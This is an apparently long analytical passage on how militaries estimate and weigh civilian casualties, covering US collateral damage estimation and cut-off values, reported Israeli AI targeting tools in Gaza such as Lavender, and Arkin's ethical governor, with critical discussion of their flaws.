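The Joint Chiefs of Staff also list exclusions that apply even when a target is correctly identified. The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, so it would not have counted the children who walked into the courtyard in the invented strike. Its data on weapon effects assume rolling ground and soft soil, but those effects can reach considerably further over flat, open terrain. The Joint Chiefs do not require the procedure for tank guns, or for most cannon and rockets that aircraft fire directly at a target, though the legal duties still apply to those attacks.

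The method also excludes secondary explosions, which occur when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel. One occurred in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017, according to the Pentagon's investigation. US forces bombed a building to kill two Islamic State snipers who were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

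Defense Daily, a trade publication, used released military documents to describe the decision. Planners did not make even an informal estimate of civilian casualties, because the threat was immediate and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians and would not have approved it if he had. John Emery, who has written on algorithms and ethical care in targeting, told Defense Daily that the harm was foreseeable and that the United States had been negligent.

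A formal estimate might not have prevented the deaths, because an analyst who believed the building was almost empty would have entered a very low population, and the method would not have accounted for the explosives. The stronger criticism is that planners treated two-day-old observations as good evidence about a building in the middle of a battle.

#### Deaths, injuries and grief

The official estimate counts casualties, which the Joint Chiefs define as people who are dead, missing, ill or injured. This definition comes from the way armed forces account for their own personnel. An estimate of 8 could therefore mean eight deaths, or one death and seven broken arms. The worksheet does not separate deaths from other casualties, so a commander cannot tell from the total how many people the staff expect to die.

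The worksheet has columns for a building's use, size and population, but not for the occupants' ages or the severity of their injuries. If two parents are expected to die while their three children are at school, outside the hazard area, the estimate includes the parents but not the children. The estimate also omits the loss of a home, since analysts consider damage to neighbouring buildings mainly as a cause of injury.

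No one could predict grief from floor space, and adding an invented score for it would not make the estimate more accurate. The danger is that a commander will mistake the estimate for a full description of the harm. The Joint Chiefs insist that analysts never present it as a precise "casualty count" and require them to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind their efforts to reduce harm. Commanders may not take in those qualifications when they have only minutes to decide.

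### Reverberating effects

Reverberating effects are later, indirect harms, such as illness after a strike cuts off a water supply. The US procedure covers some of them. If an attack would release toxic chemicals or radioactive material, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the plume and estimates the casualties. The Naval Oceanographic Office does the same for floods from damaged dams and raised canals. Analysts add these figures to the level 5 total. If they can keep the weapon's effects away from a nearby hazard, they leave the casualties that hazard could cause out of the total but still warn the commander about the hazard.

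The formula has no similar step for the loss of an essential service. For a strike on a power station, analysts count the people in and around the station but not the patients in a hospital that loses electricity. They must also ask whether an attack would severely affect civilian health over a wide area or a long time. That question could be read broadly to cover a failed water system, but the Joint Chiefs' examples are floods, fires and toxic releases. CICDE gives the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital and calls for a particular effort to estimate the consequences, but it offers no method.

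This gap could be larger than any error in the formula. In *Deciding under algorithms*, the legal researcher Geairon argues that the worst humanitarian consequences of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from prolonged disruption rather than the initial strikes. She gives no casualty figures to support the comparison, but the mechanism is well known. Pumps need electricity, and hospitals need both electricity and water. She also argues that the law requires attackers to consider such indirect harm, though lawyers disagree about how indirect the harm can be before this duty no longer applies.

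#### Models of dependent infrastructure

Engineers already use AI to predict how a power failure spreads through a grid and which services it affects. Geairon proposes that armed forces could use similar models to compare attacks on infrastructure that serves both soldiers and civilians. Such a model represents services as a network. It needs to include what each service depends on, how long its backup lasts and how quickly engineers can repair it.

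In a hypothetical case, a strike cuts power to a pumping station for five days. The station has half a day of generator fuel, and the hospital it supplies has two days of water in its tank. The hospital therefore has no water for the last two and a half days of the outage. If engineers restored the power after two days, the hospital would not run out. A planner could use this result to target a part that engineers can replace quickly, or to choose a different target. To estimate casualties, the planner would also need to estimate how many patients would die or fall ill without water.

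An attacker may know the layout of a power grid but not how much fuel is in a generator. Geairon points out that data sets often miss improvised repairs, alternative networks and the informal routes that aid workers use. These omissions could make the predicted harm too high or too low. For example, a map of a city's official water system might show a district as adequately supplied after its pipes had failed, so a model would underestimate how much people depended on the one remaining well.

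She cites no test of a military infrastructure model against an actual strike, and says that military uses of these tools remain largely undocumented in public. Their success in managing peacetime grids is limited evidence that they would work in war, when engineers may be unable to reach the damage and the same grid may be hit again the next day. A rough model could still be useful if it prompted staff to find out which hospital depends on a substation before approving an attack on that substation.

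### Testing the estimates

The estimate of how far a weapon's effects reach is the best-tested part of the procedure. The Joint Chiefs draw their data from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and a joint technical group accredits the tools that calculate hazard distances. The estimated radius of an explosion can therefore be reasonably trusted under the stated conditions, but this testing does not show that the final casualty estimate is accurate, because that also depends on population density, the casualty factor and the identity of the target.

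In a 2018 study, Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, and his co-authors found that the US procedure had "never been calibrated with real world data" to test its accuracy in operations. Lewis had helped write a 2010 military study that called for such a check. When Defense Daily asked him around January 2021 why nobody had done it, he said the work had no dedicated resources and nobody was responsible for it. The Joint Chiefs have revised the instruction since the 2018 study, but the revision alone does not show that anyone has carried out the check.

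It is hard to tell whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. Analysts round up their totals and use hazard distances that allow for the least accurate guidance system, which raises the estimates. Leaving out pedestrians and secondary explosions lowers them. According to the 2018 study, comparing the estimates with real strikes could help correct those that hide danger to civilians and remove restrictions that protect nobody. Lewis told Defense Daily that strikes on buildings regularly caused civilian casualties that nobody had expected when the strikes were approved.

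Software does much of the measuring and arithmetic. By 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had authorised two programs for this purpose, and a 2019 Air Force document said that the services had to use a tool called DCiDE. Central Command told Defense Daily that the method was not an algorithm and that such tools needed direct input from trained analysts. The Pentagon had released no data on whether DCiDE helped to reduce civilian casualties. A program can measure a building faster and more consistently than a tired analyst can, but its estimate will still be wrong if it uses the wrong population density.

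The Joint Targeting School trains analysts in a course of about 40 hours. To qualify, they must score at least 80% on both a written and a practical exam. A one-hour lesson on automated tools comes after the exams and is not required. The exams therefore test whether analysts understand the method, but not whether they can spot an error in the software's output.

### AI tools for assessing the civilian environment

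AI could improve the inputs to the formula by helping staff find out who is living near a target. Staff may need to combine maps, satellite images and reports from aid groups to learn which hospitals are still open or where displaced families have gathered. If this takes days, staff choosing hundreds of targets may do it for only a few. Using AI to cut the work to minutes would make the check feasible for many more strikes and give commanders less excuse for skipping it.

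The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, has worked on two such tools. One builds on the Maven Smart System to give commands more information about the civilian environment. A defence official called it a "better layer of protection" in The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The other is a prototype AI assistant that runs on AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and uses the centre's data on civilian harm.

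In one Army training exercise, the assistant reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97%. The figure comes from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), in which the centre was reporting on its own product. The Intercept obtained the report before its publication. Several other Army units have asked for access to the assistant, which suggests that soldiers find it useful.

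The Intercept reports the time saved but not the assistant's accuracy, and an assistant could finish in 18 minutes while missing half the shelters in a district. To test accuracy, the Army could have specialists assess the same area independently, then compare the two results for missing places, outdated records and invented records. The test would need to include districts with poor data, where staff most need help and a confident summary could mislead them most. The centre has few specialists to do this work, because its staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year.

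Testing casualty estimates against real strikes would require reliable records of civilian harm. The Pentagon was building a data platform for such records, and in February 2025 it was on track for first use that October, according to the Department of War Inspector General (2026). Work on the platform stopped when the department changed its priorities and reallocated resources, according to The Intercept's account of the centre's report.

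## Numerical limits on civilian deaths

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. If the limit for the hypothetical garage strike were five, the commander could approve the small missile, which is expected to kill three civilians, but would need a superior's approval for the large bomb, which is expected to kill eleven. In US campaigns, that superior could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or the president, according to Defense Daily.

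Being above or below the limit does not determine whether a strike is lawful, because the requirements of proportionality and precautions apply whatever the number. According to an article in The Cipher Brief that defends Israel's targeting, the duty to take precautions matters far more in operations than proportionality.

People usually describe the US limit as a number of deaths, but the US casualty formula gives a single total for the dead and the injured, so the units don't match. Planners also need a casualty estimate to apply any limit, and they made none for the 2017 Mosul strike.

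### US limits from 2001 to 2018

Some accounts date the American limits to 2011, while others describe a limit of 30 civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The practice seems to be older than its name. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the Predator drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily how it began.

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, in Kandahar. The air commander wanted to strike, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida refused because four other people were near Omar and nobody could prove they weren't civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

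According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference several months later to set limits in advance. If the limit was six and the screen showed four possible civilians, a commander could go ahead and tell the lawyers to stand down. This led to the limit of 30 in Iraq in 2003, and by 2011 the military was calling such limits "non-combatant casualty cut-off values". On this account, the limit began as a way to end an argument about civilians. Gersten is one participant remembering events from long before, and he thinks numerical limits are a mistake. Still, his account explains the dates better than the idea that the limits were invented in 2011.

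The limits varied with the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration, the limit for most targets was zero, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Officers could request a higher limit, so a limit of zero did not rule out every strike that might kill a civilian. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15. Austin told him to do as he saw best "100 times out of 100".

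The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine. A spokesman said the Pentagon had not found them "effective or useful". The 2015 instruction on collateral damage estimation still included a step in which staff compared their estimate with a cut-off value, and the next edition dropped that step. The change does not by itself prevent a commander from setting a number for a particular campaign, and outsiders rarely see the rules of engagement in which such a number would appear.

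Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had a more basic objection. His team took its population figures from old Iraqi censuses, and he asked what use the limit was if nobody could trust the estimate of civilian deaths that staff compared with it.

### Closer scrutiny or permission to kill

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, interprets the cut-off value as the point at which a commander should pass the decision to a more senior officer, who has more time, more information and a wider view of the campaign. In his view, the value was never meant to define how many civilian deaths the law allows.

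Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, defended the limits for a similar reason. She told Defense Daily that without a number, nothing forces the military to discuss what level of civilian harm is acceptable before it enters a new theatre. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. Woods did not set out that evidence in the interview, and the effect of the number would be hard to isolate, because a leadership that sets a limit of one is probably also telling its forces in other ways to be careful. Woods himself stressed the clear message from the leadership.

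In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) argues that a numerical limit on civilian deaths acts as an anchor. Anchoring is the tendency to judge later information by the first number one receives. If the limit is 20, an estimate of 12 can look restrained, even to an officer who might have found 12 deaths shocking without the limit. Dorsey argues that the limit formally defines an amount of harm as tolerable, and that commanders may come to treat an estimate below it as an answer to the legal question of proportionality. She thinks software makes this worse because it produces many estimates quickly and presents them as statistically sound. She bases her argument on the general psychology of anchoring and does not compare commanders who had a limit with commanders who had none.

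David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected by contrast that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against Islamic State, which gave the group more time to commit atrocities. If he is right about the delay, a strict limit leads to some deaths that are missing from the estimate, because nobody counts the people the enemy kills in the meantime.

Corn and Dorsey may both be right, but about different limits. A limit of zero forces a conversation over even one expected death, while a limit of 20 lets an officer approve 19 without consulting anyone and so works mostly as permission. If Austin approved every request, having to call him added little scrutiny, unless the prospect of the call led officers to drop their weaker requests.

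### Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly combined high limits on civilian deaths with software that found targets quickly. Much of the public account comes from two investigations. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. In December 2024, the *New York Times* drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to GMA News' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. Many of the people quoted are anonymous. The British defence think tank RUSI warns in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

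Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, according to Fortune (2024). The Jerusalem Post, relaying *Washington Post* reporting, dates the program to 2020 and lists factors that could raise a score, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. Civilians who flee their homes during a war also change addresses and phones.

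In February 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it was Lavender or another program built on the same technology. The tool learns from a group of suspected militants and a much larger group of people with no label, a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers don't have to confirm who is a civilian, but because the unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered fighters, they cannot simply count how many civilians the program flags by mistake.

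Officers set the score above which a person could become a target. The Lavender database identified 37,000 people, according to a *Guardian* figure cited in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024). ThePrint reported that the officers who spoke to +972 knew Lavender had an error rate of 10%. If that means that one flagged person in ten was not a militant, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly flagged.

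The true share could be higher, because it depends on who counts as a militant. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* reports that sources told the *Guardian* the machine began to return new kinds of people when people defined a Hamas operative more broadly. Fortune reports that the training data included civil defence workers.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, listed buildings and other structures to attack, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. Analysts could query it, and it drew on estimates from the other programs. The military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). By mid-December 2023, ten weeks into the war, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets.

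Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts operators when a target reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. It also warned that phone locations are too imprecise to show that a given person is in a given building. An intelligence officer quoted in the +972 investigation, as copied on Transcend, said the army bombed militants in their homes "as a first option" because a home was much easier to hit.

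According to the +972 extract in Longreads (2024), officers would spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. This check can catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a male teacher or a man using a militant's old phone.

### The number of deaths allowed per target

In the first weeks of the war, the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender had marked, two sources told +972. Previously it had allowed none in strikes on low-ranking militants. The army several times approved killing more than 100 civilians to kill a single battalion or brigade commander, according to the text archived by the AI Incident Database. One of those strikes, on 2 December 2023, targeted the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion. "We knew that we would kill over 100 civilians" in that strike,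 said a source quoted in Dawn.

The *Times* found that an order issued immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians, which in effect set a cut-off value. The order covered attacks on rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours. Earlier, the army might have waited until they were outside and alone. According to Country News, the high command on a few occasions approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

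The military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, the *Times* reported. A limit per strike does not cap the total, so fifty strikes at the limit of 20 could kill 1,000 civilians without any of them needing higher approval.

The two investigations agree closely on the figures of 20 and 100, and the *Times* reporting is extensive enough that these figures are unlikely to have begun as one officer's exaggeration. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The Forward describes a strike from the *Times* investigation that targeted a senior Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander without warning and killed 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. These records of deaths support the reported limits but do not prove them,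 because they do not show how many deaths the planners expected.

#### The Israeli military's denials

The military gave its fullest reply in an April 2024 statement, which the *Guardian* published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders had to assess the expected harm and advantage of each strike individually. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Schrader reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also said an intelligence officer and a field commander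 must approve every target.

In November 2023, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to another article in the AI Incident Database. The military disputes reports that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously, on a page first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026 (IDF, 2024).

Some of the military's account is compatible with the investigations. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel released bombs, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has formally reviewed it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because the head of AI at Unit 8200 had described a tool that does this and said Israel first used it in Gaza in 2021.

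The statement said that officers did not judge harm by category, but it did not say how many deaths an officer could approve alone. Eight months later the military told the *Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement, but insisted that its methods had been lawful.

### The occupancy estimate

A limit of 20 means little unless someone estimates how many people are in the building. The Israeli military reportedly did this for many strikes by combining old population figures with the movement of phones. The *Times* called the method a "crude statistical model", according to Daily Sabah. In June 2025, two intelligence sources explained the arithmetic in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*:

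expected residents = residents before the war × (1 − share of the neighbourhood thought to have left)

If ten people lived in a house and the system estimated that 80% of the neighbourhood had left, it showed two.

The Israeli military used phone locations and population figures to estimate how many civilians remained in each part of Gaza, and both inputs were weak. In October 2023, officers showed reporters a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left. The map drew on the locations of more than a million phones, but Israel had cut the electricity supply and many people could not charge their phones. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system in the code of a public Israeli military website. The population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

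Even with perfect inputs, the result would not be reliable for a single building. For example, if 20 civilians lived in a building before the war and 75% of the neighbourhood's residents have since left, the formula gives 5 expected civilians, although everyone in that building may have stayed.

Families tend to leave or stay together, and the residents of a whole building may do the same. Suppose 100 buildings each housed 20 people, and 75 are now empty while 25 are still full. A neighbourhood estimate that 500 of the original 2,000 people remain would be correct, but it averages 5 people per building, which is too high for the empty buildings and too low for the full ones. The overestimates do not reduce the risk to people in the full buildings. With a cut-off value of 10, an officer could approve a strike on any of the 100 buildings, including the 25 that each hold 20 people.

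Buildings that the army wants to bomb are also not typical of their neighbourhoods. If Where's Daddy reports that a militant has come home to his family, that is evidence that the family has stayed. Suppose five of the 20 civilians are relatives who are there with him. Applying the 25% to the other 15 gives 3.75, so the expected number of civilians present rises from 5 to 8.75. A system that located the target but used the neighbourhood average for everyone around him would leave out its best evidence of who else was there.

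The sources told +972 Magazine that officers often relied on the calculation without examining the house in detail. Areas where 20% or fewer of the residents supposedly remained appeared green on the army's tables. One source said his whole area of Khan Younis was green and "it clearly wasn't". In May 2025 a strike there hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband later died of his wounds. The military said it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The article does not report what the system showed for that house. At one bombed school, according to the article, three times as many civilians died as the army had estimated were there.

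According to the same sources, the army did not count the civilian dead after its strikes, so it could not find out that its estimates were too low. Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, said relying on such imprecise figures could violate the duty to take precautions. The magazine published no reply from the military. In its 2024 statement, the military had said it used various methods to make the most accurate assessment that circumstances allowed.

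### What the software computed and what commanders chose

On the published accounts, people made the choices that set how much harm the system could do.

| Question | What the software reportedly computed | What people reportedly chose |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a target? | A score for resemblance to suspected militants | Whom to use as examples, and which score was high enough |
| When to strike? | An alert that a phone had reached a place | To attack people in their homes |
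| How many civilians are there? | Pre-war residents times the share thought to remain | To accept that figure without checking the house |
| How many deaths are acceptable? | Nothing | Up to 20 for a junior operative, over 100 for some commanders |

In 100 strikes on people flagged by Lavender, an error rate of 10% would mean about ten men wrongly targeted. The limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would let officers accept up to 2,000 in the same 100 strikes. That figure is a maximum, not a forecast, and when a flag is wrong, everyone else in the house also dies for no military gain. But even a perfect classifier would not have lowered the maximum. Sources told +972 Magazine that the mass killing of civilians resulted directly from the army's policies on civilian harm, not from a mistake.

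The software still mattered, because it let the army apply those policies to far more people. A high limit for junior militants would do less harm if analysts could find only a few of them a week, but with tens of thousands of names and an automatic alert when each man went home, it applied to a large part of Gaza's housing. The occupancy estimate then put expected civilian deaths within the limit for more of those homes.

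The limit also did not account for the military advantage expected from each strike. After Israel resumed its attacks in March 2025, most of the militants it targeted were low-level and some had no rank, the two sources said. One said the important ones were already dead or well hidden, so the army was "forcefully looking for targets". Proportionality requires a commander to accept less civilian harm as the expected advantage shrinks, but the limit was the same for every junior operative.

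## Methods for weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which a fixed limit on deaths does not. Any program that ranks strike options also makes this comparison, even if it ignores the harm and so gives it no weight. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a planning program has to rank three ways of attacking a target. Staff have scored the military advantage of each option from 0 to 10 and estimated how many civilians it would kill.

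| Option | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 |

### Weights, caps and ordered rules

A program that ranks the options by military advantage alone picks option A. Its designers may have asked only for the option most likely to destroy the target and left civilian harm out of the scoring rule, without deciding that civilian deaths don't matter.

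Another program might subtract the harm from the advantage:

score = advantage − (weight × expected deaths)

The weight is the number of points of advantage that one expected death cancels out.

| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | A |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 5 | B |
| 2 | −14 | 2 | 5 | C |

A ranks first at weights below about 0.22, B between 0.22 and 1, and C above 1. B and C tie at a weight of 1 because B offers three more points of advantage and kills three more civilians. Anyone who prefers B to C therefore values a point of advantage at one civilian life or more, even if they have never written down a weight.

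A program can also cap the harm. It discards every option whose expected deaths exceed the cap, then picks the remaining option with the greatest advantage. It picks C with a cap of 0, B with a cap of 5 and A with a cap of 15. The cap is stricter than a casualty cut-off value, because exceeding the cut-off only sends the decision to a higher commander. But the program ignores differences in expected deaths among the remaining options. With a cap of 15, it would pick A, with twelve expected deaths, over a fourth option with an advantage of 9.9 and no expected deaths.

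An ordered rule avoids that result. The program first finds the options that would achieve the mission, then picks the one that would kill the fewest civilians. This is close to the legal duty of precautions, but the choice depends on how the commander defines the mission. If the mission requires an advantage of at least 5, the program picks C. If it requires at least 7, the program picks B, and if it requires at least 9, only A qualifies. The program would then pick A even if it were expected to kill 1,200 people instead of 12, so an ordered rule needs a separate test for excessive harm.

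Each of these programs also needs to include the option of not attacking. In the subtraction method, that option scores 0 because it has no advantage and no deaths. If the weight is 3 and C is unavailable, A scores −26 and B scores −1. A program that compares only attacks will recommend B, even though B scores lower than not attacking.

### Expected deaths and worst cases

The deaths in the table are averages, and very different risks can have the same average. For example, one strike may be certain to kill five civilians, while another has a 10% chance of killing fifty and a 90% chance of killing nobody. Both average five deaths, so a program that uses only averages will treat them as equal if they offer the same military advantage.

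Someone who cares only about total deaths over a long campaign has some reason to agree, since a hundred strikes of either kind would kill about 500 people. The choice is harder for a single strike. The uncertain strike will probably kill nobody, and no individual is sure to die in it. But if it goes badly, it could kill several whole families at once and leave nobody to look after the survivors.

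A designer who thinks that fifty deaths together are more than ten times as bad as five can square the number of deaths before averaging. A strike certain to kill five people then scores 25 for harm, and one with a 10% chance of killing fifty and a 90% chance of killing no one scores 250. Critics would reply that each victim loses the same thing, however many others die.

Staff can sometimes remove the uncertainty. Suppose the 10% is the chance that families are sheltering in the basement tonight. If a reliable source could confirm whether they are there, the commander could call off the strike when they were, and expected deaths would fall from five to almost none. The same check would not lower expected deaths if five people were already known to be present. A display that gives only the average hides this difference, so staff may overlook a precaution that the law may require.

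Suppose one strike is certain to kill five civilians, and another has a 10% chance of killing 50 in a basement that nobody can check. Both average five deaths, but the second calls for more caution because small probabilities are hard to estimate. If the true chance is 20%, the average doubles to ten deaths. In the 2017 Mosul strike, planners thought civilians were unlikely to be in the building, and more than 100 died. A cautious system should therefore prefer a smaller harm that staff understand well to an unchecked risk of mass casualties. If the 10% estimate is right, however, choosing the certain strike will usually mean killing five people when the other strike would have killed nobody.

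Whether a strike passes a cap on civilian deaths also depends on which figure the program compares with the cap. With a cap of ten, both strikes pass if the program uses the average. The uncertain strike fails if the program uses the worst case, and counts as harmless if it uses the most likely outcome. A programmer cannot tell from the treaty's phrase "may be expected" which figure to use. A system could at least show the average, the chance of no deaths, and the worst plausible outcome with its probability.

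### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program a check of this kind is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in 2009, with support from the US Army Research Office. Arkin presented the wider design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* and hypothesized that robots can behave more ethically in battle than humans currently can. The team built the governor for autonomous weapons, but a decision-support system could run the same check on an option before recommending it to a commander.

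The ethical governor, named after the device that kept steam engines running at a safe speed, sits between the program that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the point of release, or block the attack.

#### Constraints

The governor starts with the output of the robot's sensors, which label each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. Before the mission, people set how certain each label must be. The governor combines the labels with maps and mission data to produce statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".

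It then compares these statements with a list of constraints. Each constraint has a plain description, a source, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, one prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The governor keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in long-term memory, and two people must give permission to change them. It keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission in short-term memory.

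If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack. If none applies, it still blocks the attack unless there is an obligation, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. Both checks depend on what the statements include. If the robot's data listed the school in Minab only as a Revolutionary Guard building, a prohibition on attacking schools would not apply.

#### The proportionality routine

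If an attack passes these tests, a routine searches for a weapon and a release point. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries each release point from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and rejects any that would break a prohibition. For each remaining point, it estimates what the designers call "carnage", which combines structural damage with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It keeps the point with the lowest carnage.

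The governor then checks whether that harm is acceptable, given the military necessity of the target on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the harm is too great, the routine moves to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. If it runs out of weapons, the governor blocks the attack.

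The routine therefore combines an ordered rule with a cap that rises with the target's importance. This improves on a fixed cap because it allows little harm when the target is unimportant. But at level 5 the table permits "high" collateral damage, which is the top category and has no upper limit. The designers described the values as purely hypothetical. For a real system, someone would have to decide how many deaths count as "medium" and how to combine a destroyed wall and a dead civilian in one measure of collateral damage.

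The search also has a flaw that matters for precautions. It minimises harm among the release points for one weapon but not among weapons, because the algorithm as published stops at the first weapon whose lowest-carnage position is acceptable. Suppose weapons A, B and C, in order of effectiveness, would all neutralise the target, and twelve deaths count as "medium". For a target at level 3, the algorithm would accept A without examining B or C.

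#### What the tests showed

The team tested the governor in a simulator called MissionLab and described two scenarios in detail. A simulated drone carried missiles and bombs and by default tried to attack every enemy it identified. In the first scenario, it found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. Because this rule protected the place rather than the mourners, it would not have applied to a funeral in an open field.

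In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments. It found one that spared both buildings, but the people in the taxi might die. The governor allowed the attack because no release point eliminated the danger to civilians and the rules permitted limited harm for that target.

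These runs showed that the software could apply its rules when it had the right information. The researchers assumed that a robot would be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough, and called this a major assumption. They also invented the weapons figures. Neither scenario compared the governor with a human crew, so the tests did not address Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers.

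The design lets operators override the system. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would then go to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He also said he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the architecture. In an interview with Weng, he said his group had developed a version for health care. The wider architecture includes a mechanism modelled on guilt, which a later section covers.

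### The objection to putting numbers on proportionality

Critics of such programs argue that military advantage and civilian lives share no unit. If staff had scored advantage in the invented table from 0 to 100, the three options would have scored 100, 80 and 50. A weight of 0.5 would then give A 94 points, B 78.5 and C 50, so the program would pick A instead of B even though the strikes were the same. A weight is meaningful only on a particular scale, and the value of destroying a headquarters has no natural scale.

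Even if the scale were fixed, the result would still depend on who estimated the advantage. If a second officer gave B an advantage of 6 instead of 8 on the original scale, B's score at a weight of 0.5 would fall to 4.5 and the program would pick C. Staff can count the dead after a strike, though they often don't, but nobody can measure whether the advantage was really an 8.

Dorsey warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and push aside ethical deliberation and legal reasoning. She sees these systems as part of a longer trend in which armed forces turn complex judgements into thresholds and statistical models. The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll trace that trend to cost-benefit thinking, which treats a strike as an optimisation problem and civilian harm as a quantity to minimise.

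During the Vietnam War, the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores relied on subjective reports, some people manipulated the data, and the results did not reflect actual conditions in the villages. Critics coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after Robert McNamara, the defense secretary at the time, for the wider mistake of ignoring whatever is hard to measure. A table that records civilian harm only as deaths can lead to the same mistake, because it leaves out displacement, lost livelihoods and untreated illness.

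Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule such as a speed limit can be applied by measurement, while a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" requires judgement about the circumstances. Proportionality is much closer to a standard. A program trained on past strikes could learn which features usually went with approval, but that would not explain why the harm from a particular strike is or isn't excessive. On this view, software may supply information about a strike but should not make recommendations about whether it is proportionate.

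The objection is right that no formula can discover the correct weight, but a commander still has to weigh harm against advantage, because choosing B over C means accepting three expected deaths for some extra advantage. Gillard (2018) says that once an attacker has identified the expected harm, "a value or weight must be assigned to it" and balanced against the value of the advantage. That weight does not have to be a number. She would include disease in the harm and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental injury, although it is currently hard to identify and quantify.

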